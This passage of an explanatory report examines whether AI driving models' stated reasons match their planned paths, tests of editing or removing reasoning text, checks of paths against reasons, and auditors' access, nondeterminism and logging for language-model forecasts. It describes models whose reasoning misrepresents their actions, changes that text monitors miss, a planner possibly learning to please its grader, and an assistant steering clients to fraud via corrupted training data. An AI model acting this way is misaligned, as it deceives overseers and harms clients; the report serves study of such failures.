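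Any change of wording might shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect:

effect of meaning = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

For example, if reversing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the path by 0.9 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 meters, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 meters. To show whether that effect is large, it was compared with how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked out. The table gives the movement in meters, averaged over the whole path.

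| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the decision | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| A fixed template negates the decision | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| A decision from another scene replaces it | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The text is missing | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Dots replace the text | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| The cameras are blank (no paraphrase subtracted) | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.41 |

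KAIST and Uber both found that rewriting ORION's stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, while removing the text or replacing it with dots had a clear effect. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

Alpamayo 1.5 planned much the same path with no stated reason as with a paraphrase of its own reason. A sentence that contradicts its reason can change the planned path, but the model apparently doesn't need a stated reason to produce its usual path.

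### Removing the object that the reason names

To test whether the models' stated reasons depend on what is in the scene, Manalu and colleagues removed the objects that the models had named. If Alpamayo had mentioned a stopped truck, for example, software located the truck, followed it through every frame and camera view, and filled in the road behind it. They used editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, corrected the outlines by hand, and discarded any case where traces of the object remained. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by a fourth model, AutoVLA.

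The models never treated the missing object as still present in their new reasons. This is good evidence that they base their references to objects on the images, though a model that only listed the objects in view would also pass the test. The planned path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

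The researchers also checked whether the model's path ended on the stated side when its unedited reason mentioned going left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance, while AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 on one dataset. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because the researchers looked only at which side the path ended on.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example of how a curved road can make that measure misleading. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the direction the car had been facing. This was because the road curved right. Relative to the center of its lane, the car moved from 0.96 meters right to 0.54 meters left, as Alpamayo had written. Many of Alpamayo's reasons concern similarly small shifts, which a bend could easily hide.

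Yu and colleagues compared paths with stated reasons by hand, taking the road into account, and found that 74 of 100 matched. Those 100 cases had already passed a check for accuracy and safety and covered all kinds of maneuvers, so the figure does not directly correct KAIST's near-chance result. It does suggest that KAIST's result overstates how often paths and reasons disagree.

### Why the results differ

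Uber describes the influence of text on Alpamayo 1.5 as strong and KAIST describes it as weak, but their measurements are closer than these words suggest. The 20 meters came from a false report repeated at every step of a drive, whereas KAIST changed one reason and measured one plan. The fairer comparison is with Uber's figure for a single plan, 0.39 meters after two seconds. If the false report makes the car brake steadily, the gap grows with the square of time:

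0.39 × (6.4 / 2)² ≈ 4.0 meters after 6.4 seconds

Rewriting or negating the decision moved the end of KAIST's paths by about 2 meters. The two figures differ by a factor of about two, but the comparison is rough because the edits were different and KAIST's figure includes sideways movement.

The simulator could easily account for that. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and CARLA's artificial images probably weaken the model's vision, which would increase the text's influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as upper limits. Their streets were also empty, so no traffic could reduce the influence of the false report. Their test with a stopped car showed that a prominent obstacle can cancel that influence entirely. KAIST's recordings, by contrast, included trucks, barriers and other vehicles.

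KAIST's comparison with blanking the cameras also makes the effect look small. Blanking them leaves the model with no view of the road, so almost any other change will seem minor beside it. A path that ends 2 meters from where it should is still off by more than half the width of a typical lane.

*CausalDriveBench*, published in September 2026, is much harder to reconcile with either study. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 five contradictory reasons in a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. The reasons called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None of them measurably changed the planned path. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative".

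This conclusion rests on one scene, and the researchers present the result as plots and verbal ratings, without distances. A shift of 0.4 meters could be hard to notice on such a plot. But Alpamayo 1.5 still did not respond to the text when the researchers also hid the camera images and the record of the car's movement. Another model, OpenREAD, began to respond once they hid the images. If strong visual evidence were the only reason Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond to the text, it should have begun to respond too when that evidence was hidden.

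The inserted text may never have reached the path decoder. Uber and KAIST both tested their insertion method by putting a model's own text back, but Chembu and colleagues do not mention such a test. Inserting Uber's sentence about a stationary car into the same scene, with Uber's software, would help settle the matter. For now the result is unexplained, and one scene does not outweigh KAIST's 349.

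### How often the reason fits the scene

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) report the lowest estimate, an overall fidelity of 42.5%, after running Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. This is the average of two scores, 35.3% for naming the right objects and 49.6% for naming the action that the path carried out.

The first score divides the number of objects that appear in both the text and the scene by the number that appear in either. Suppose the scene contains a car ahead, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the text mentions only the car ahead. The score is one in three, even if the car ahead was the only object that mattered. NVIDIA trained the model to mention only the factors behind its decision, so low scores are partly an expected result of the training. For the same reason, the 94 runs in which the text omitted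 a nearby pedestrian do not show that the model failed to detect those pedestrians. The researchers identified objects and actions by keywords, which also introduces errors.

The finding about stopping is more worrying but has a similar weakness. In 37.9% of cases where the text mentioned stopping, the path did not end with the car nearly stopped. But a car braking gently from 50 km/h, slowing by 2 meters per second every second, needs about seven seconds to stop, so a 6.4-second path could fail this test even if it matched the text.

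Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each. In 38 of 265 runs, the path changed but the sentence did not, so anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the change. In 221 runs both changed, which they classify as faithful. But in 88 of the 100 clips, the sentence had already varied between ordinary runs, so many of those sentences might have changed anyway.

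Yu and colleagues' estimate is more convincing because people judged whether each reason was accurate, safe and logical. The reviewers accepted 100 of the 150 reasons that Alpamayo 1.5 gave in computer reconstructions of real drives. Most of the rejected reasons (43 of 50) misdescribed the scene or included something the images did not support. The reviewers accepted 61 of 75 reasons about keeping the lane but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose unusually varied scenes, so ordinary driving may produce fewer errors.

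In Uber's simulated scenes with a pedestrian standing or walking in the lane, the two Alpamayo models hallucinated in 17 to 21% of steps, and ORION did so in 50 to 72%. ORION named the color of a nearby red light correctly only 54% of the time.

### Training models to give consistent reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, began by comparing Alpamayo's reasons before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The training often improved the path even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a different planner to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before its path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checked each link:

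- Does the description fit the images?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the decision?
- Does the path fit the justification?

The planner received a higher reward when Pinocchio rated these links consistent. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a version rewarded for matching expert reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. Its average path error was 4.32 meters, slightly higher than the path-only version's 4.17 meters.

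Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled Pinocchio's training examples and also graded the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Gemini's grades matched the majority verdict of human judges in about 87 to 95% of cases, though, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency does not prove faithfulness.

They also added fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images. Both the reasoning and the path responded properly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, so it is weak evidence that consistency helps in emergencies.

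Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding Alpamayo 1.5 for reasoning that agreed with the path discouraged other kinds of reasoning. It answered 36.9% of their questions about cause and effect correctly, compared with 70.6% for a general-purpose model from the family NVIDIA built it on. Their explanation is tentative because it is based on three differently trained models. Alpamayo also scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing, so it may have lost marks for answers in the wrong format.

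### Checking the path against the reason

Yu and colleagues propose comparing each path with its stated reason before the car acts, instead of retraining the model. They gave a language model the reason and the planned positions and asked whether the two matched. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this caught 18 of 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms among 74 matching pairs. When they added the car's position relative to its lane, it caught 21 mismatches and raised only 4 false alarms, mainly because the judge no longer misclassified bends in the road as maneuvers.

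People judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. The improved check flagged all seven unsafe mismatches. Because many mismatches are harmless, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily.

The check also depends on the reason being sound. In these tests, people had already removed the inaccurate, unsafe or illogical reasons, which made up a third of the total. On the road, a car that precisely followed a false reason would pass the check.

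### Checking facts before they affect the path

In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model lists facts, such as the color of the traffic light and the free distance ahead, while a separate planner proposes 32 paths. A fixed rule then removes any path that contradicts the facts. For example, if the list includes a red light and a stop line 18 meters ahead, the rule removes any path that crosses the line. A reviewer can see which fact ruled out which path and check whether that fact was true. The method does not explain why the planner chooses one of the remaining paths over the others.

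On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the rule raised the planner's driving score by 2.4 points. The researchers also changed the path in the same frames without using any facts, and the rule beat this control by 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. With perfect facts taken from maps and annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and statistically clear. Errors in the facts seem to be the main weakness, since the vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real images.

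Jain and colleagues also trained two components that took the same facts as input and learned how to use them, but neither showed a detectable benefit. In a stronger version of the system, limiting the car to the stated free distance raised the score by 0.3 points in difficult scenes, which is within the noise, and lowered it by 2.0 points in ordinary ones.

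## Access, records and repeated runs

Researchers could replace the sentences inside Alpamayo because anyone can download the model. A bank that rents a language model over the internet cannot do this, and may be unable to read what the model wrote before answering. The explanations people can get depend on what they can see and change, and on what someone saved when the model made the forecast.

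### What each kind of access can establish

| What people have | What they can find out | What they still cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether changing or removing an input changes the forecast | What happens inside the model |
| Token probabilities | The same, often with fewer runs, and how close the model came to another answer | What happens inside the model |
| Full reasoning text | Which sources and arguments the model wrote about | Whether the text describes what produced the forecast, unless they can also edit it |
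| Parameters | What the hidden states contain, and whether editing them changes the forecast | Which training records taught the model to respond this way |
| Training data | Whether the text already included the outcome and, with the parameters, a rough estimate of which records mattered | The exact effect of removing records, without retraining |

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a borrower will default, without reasoning first, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.62. Someone who can see token probabilities can read this figure from one run, while someone who sees only the answers has to estimate it from repeated runs, and needs about 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.05² ≈ 94 of them for a standard error of five percentage points. Seeing token probabilities helps less when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

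Auditors call the first level black-box access and access to the parameters white-box access, but they use "grey-box" in different ways. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means limited access to internals, such as token probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), it describes an organization that has its own prompts, documents and logs but not the model's parameters. A bank could have all of these records and still get no token probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data, source code and logs as a separate category, which makes sense because access to the parameters doesn't include them.

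### What the main providers show

In late 2026, the main commercial providers mostly offer summaries of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, newer models return no readable reasoning, only an encrypted copy that the developer sends back in the next turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, with summaries on request. Google Cloud's *Thinking* also describes summaries on request. Its introduction says that one of Google's own tools shows "the full thinking process", but its instructions say that the tool shows summaries.

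Access to token probabilities varies by model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a technical reference that lists GPT-6 models, states that developers can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support these probabilities, although GPT-5.1 did return some. Methods such as ContextCite need the probabilities, so a bank would need to check that its model provides them before choosing one.

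A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out things the reasoning included. Suppose the full reasoning mentions an influential document 80% of the time, and the summary keeps 90% of those mentions. Someone who reads only the summary would then learn about the document 72% of the time.

The restrictions also rule out some tests of faithfulness. Sarfati and colleagues forced their forecaster to answer without reasoning, but developers cannot turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2. Another useful test would keep the model's reasoning, remove a document from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. But according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's interface now returns an error if a developer sends back reasoning after changing the messages before it. The developer can have the reasoning dropped, but then the test no longer shows how the model answers with the same reasoning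 and a different prompt. For these models, the main option left is to change the input and run the whole forecast again.

### Why providers limit access

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that AI companies have become more secretive about their data and designs to keep an advantage over rivals. Anthropic gives two other reasons for encrypting its models' reasoning. Encryption helps prevent distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that a copied model could gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Reasoning can also contain private information, which anyone with a leaked transcript could read if it weren't encrypted.

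These are good reasons not to give everyone the full reasoning, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor bound to secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, received training data, chains of thought or access to model internals, and argued that they will increasingly need such access for rigorous assessments. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their own analyses on a model without being able to copy its parameters. For example, an auditor could train a probe on the provider's computers and take away only the results.

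Most of these proposals concern the safety of a whole model. A borrower who was refused a loan would also need someone with the authority to have an auditor examine the forecast in their case. The EU court's ruling on trade secrets could serve as an example, since it requires firms to give disputed information to an authority or court.

### Why the same forecast may not come back

A language model's random draws usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) proves that two copies of a model produce the same text if they have the same seed, input and settings, and their calculations match exactly. Customers of commercial services often cannot ensure these conditions. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which never guaranteed identical answers.

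Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always picks the most likely token. The answers can still vary because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down after each step, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

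Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change this order, so a forecast may depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how differences in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. For example, "likely" could become "unlikely", and the model would then continue its answer from the new word.

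The effect depends on how certain the model is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, while those from 0.2 to 0.8 could change significantly. The effect also depends on how the computer stores numbers. In tests reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), results were about 5 to 11 times less stable in a format called BF16 than in FP16, which uses the same amount of memory but keeps more digits.

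Software can avoid the batch problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some systems that run language models have begun to do this. A hospital that runs its own model could use such software, but a customer of a commercial service usually has no control over it. The same paper found that batch size hardly affects the hidden states a model computes for its prompt, so probes on the prompt should be fairly stable.

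Changes to the model itself are a more serious problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update a model without telling anyone, so investigators test a different model from the one that caused the harm. Providers also retire models. OpenAI's technical reference lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, including the dated versions that developers use to avoid unannounced changes. After a shutdown, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for the model through its standard interface. Suppose a US lender used GPT-5 to refuse a borrower on 1 December. If the borrower took most of the 60 days that the sample notice allows for requesting reasons, the lender could no longer rerun the forecast.

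### What to save when the model makes a forecast

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and any code identifying the provider's system | The same name can refer to different versions over time |
| The full prompt as the model received it, including hidden instructions | The user's question may be only a small part of it |
| The text of every retrieved document | The page behind a link can change or disappear |
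| The result of every tool the model used, such as a database query | The database will have changed |
| Settings such as temperature and reasoning effort | They affect how the model answers and how much its answers vary |
| The random seed, if the software accepts one | Repeating the same draws requires it |
| The output of every stage, including failed attempts | The final answer may not show where an error began |

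Most of this list follows Hydari and Iqbal, who recommend recording every step instead of only the final answer. Each step has to be recorded as it happens because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, the full prompt usually disappears after the request unless the software logs it. They add that training data lasts for years but usually stays with the developer. A lender that meets only the EU AI Act's general logging duty could easily lack several items on this list.

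An outside investigator also has to trust that the records are true. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an output to the model version, settings and documents used to produce it. There is no standard way to make one yet. Detailed records also create a privacy risk because they may contain medical letters or bank statements.

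Good records let investigators rerun a model and check whether a forecast was typical, even if they can't reproduce it exactly. Suppose a hospital's model gave a patient a 30% risk, and 32 reruns of the saved prompt average 22% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The original forecast is then within the model's usual variation, and chance is part of the reason it was 30%. If the reruns all fall between 2% and 8%, something is probably missing from the record or the model has changed.

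### How many runs a test needs

To find out whether a document affected a forecast, an analyst can run the model with and without it and compare the averages. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

s × √(2 / n)

With s = 0.10 and n = 32, this is 0.10 × √(1/16) = 0.025. A difference of 0.05, or five percentage points, is then exactly two standard errors, a common minimum for treating a difference as more than chance. In general, reaching two standard errors for a difference of d takes

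n = 8s² / d²

runs of each version. If the model received ten documents, testing them one at a time requires the original prompt and ten shortened ones.

| Standard deviation | Difference | Runs of each version | Total for ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 32 | 11 × 32 = 352 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 | 11 × 8 = 88 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 128 | 11 × 128 = 1,408 |

Halving the spread cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. At three minutes a forecast, the total time falls from about 17.6 hours to 4.4. Repeating runs also multiplies the computation needed for Shapley values, which is already heavy.

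An analyst can use token probabilities to reduce the spread without extra runs. Suppose a model gives "20%" a probability of 0.3, "30%" a probability of 0.5 and "40%" a probability of 0.2 as its forecast. The analyst can record the average, 29%, instead of the one number the software draws. Lowering the temperature might also reduce the spread, but the analyst would then be explaining forecasts made with different settings from the bank's.

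Even 352 runs may be too few. If a document's true effect is 0.05, the measured difference will fall below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the effect four times out of five takes about 65 runs of each version, or 715 in total. Even if none of the ten documents has any effect, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will appear to. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with fresh runs for any document that seems important.

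Removing one item at a time can mislead even without random variation. As with duplicated training examples, an article may seem unimportant only because another repeats it, so the analyst should also remove such articles together. When two inputs reinforce each other, removing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. In the bank's earlier example, replacing the low income with an average one lowers the forecast by 20 points, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 24. These add up to 44, but making both changes together lowers it by only 30. Naudot and colleagues prove that effects measured this way need not add up to the total.

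### When the forecaster is a pipeline

Suppose a bank uses a pipeline to forecast whether a company will default. The pipeline searches for news, gives the results to three language models and combines their answers. The search confuses the company with another of the same name and returns an article about the other company's bankruptcy. An explanation of the models could correctly show that the article raised the forecast risk of default, but the fault is in the search, and retraining the models would not fix it. If the search instead misses news of a large new contract, no score for the retrieved documents will reveal the omission.

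Errors like these may be common. The forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied was much less accurate when its articles did not contain the answer. When their larger model answered wrongly without reasoning, the correct answer was usually not among its candidate answers. Both results are reasons to check what the search found before studying the model.

The way a pipeline combines forecasts can also change which explanation is right. Suppose the three models forecast 20%, 30% and 70%, and removing an article lowers the third forecast to 40%. If the bank uses the average, its forecast falls from 40% to 30%. If it uses the median (the middle value), its forecast is 30% with or without the article. An explanation of the third model would still correctly name the article as a strong influence, even though the article had no effect on the bank's forecast.

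Small differences between runs can grow as they pass through a pipeline. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a model that searches a database for records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. A bank that added up a borrower's loans this way could get two different debt totals, and so two different forecasts, even if the last model in the pipeline behaved identically both times.

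Analysts can look for the cause by changing one stage and keeping the others fixed. Suppose a forecast rises from 20% on Monday to 35% on Friday, after the search has found new articles and the provider has updated the model. The bank runs every combination often enough to average out the noise:

| | Old model version | New model version |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's documents | 20% | 22% |
| Friday's documents | 32% | 35% |

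The new documents account for 12 or 13 of the 15 points and the new model for the other 2 or 3, depending on which change comes first. This test is possible only if the bank saved Monday's documents and the provider still offers the old model.

Different organizations often control different stages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay its own documents and finds that a suspicious one does not cause the behavior by itself. The provider traces the behavior to corrupted training examples, which the paper treats as a high-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant gives harmful advice but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs are responsible, and the provider has already updated the model. The paper's confidence in the provider's finding seems too high,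 given how unreliable estimates of the influence of training data can be. The finding would be more convincing if the provider retrained the model without those examples and the behavior disappeared.
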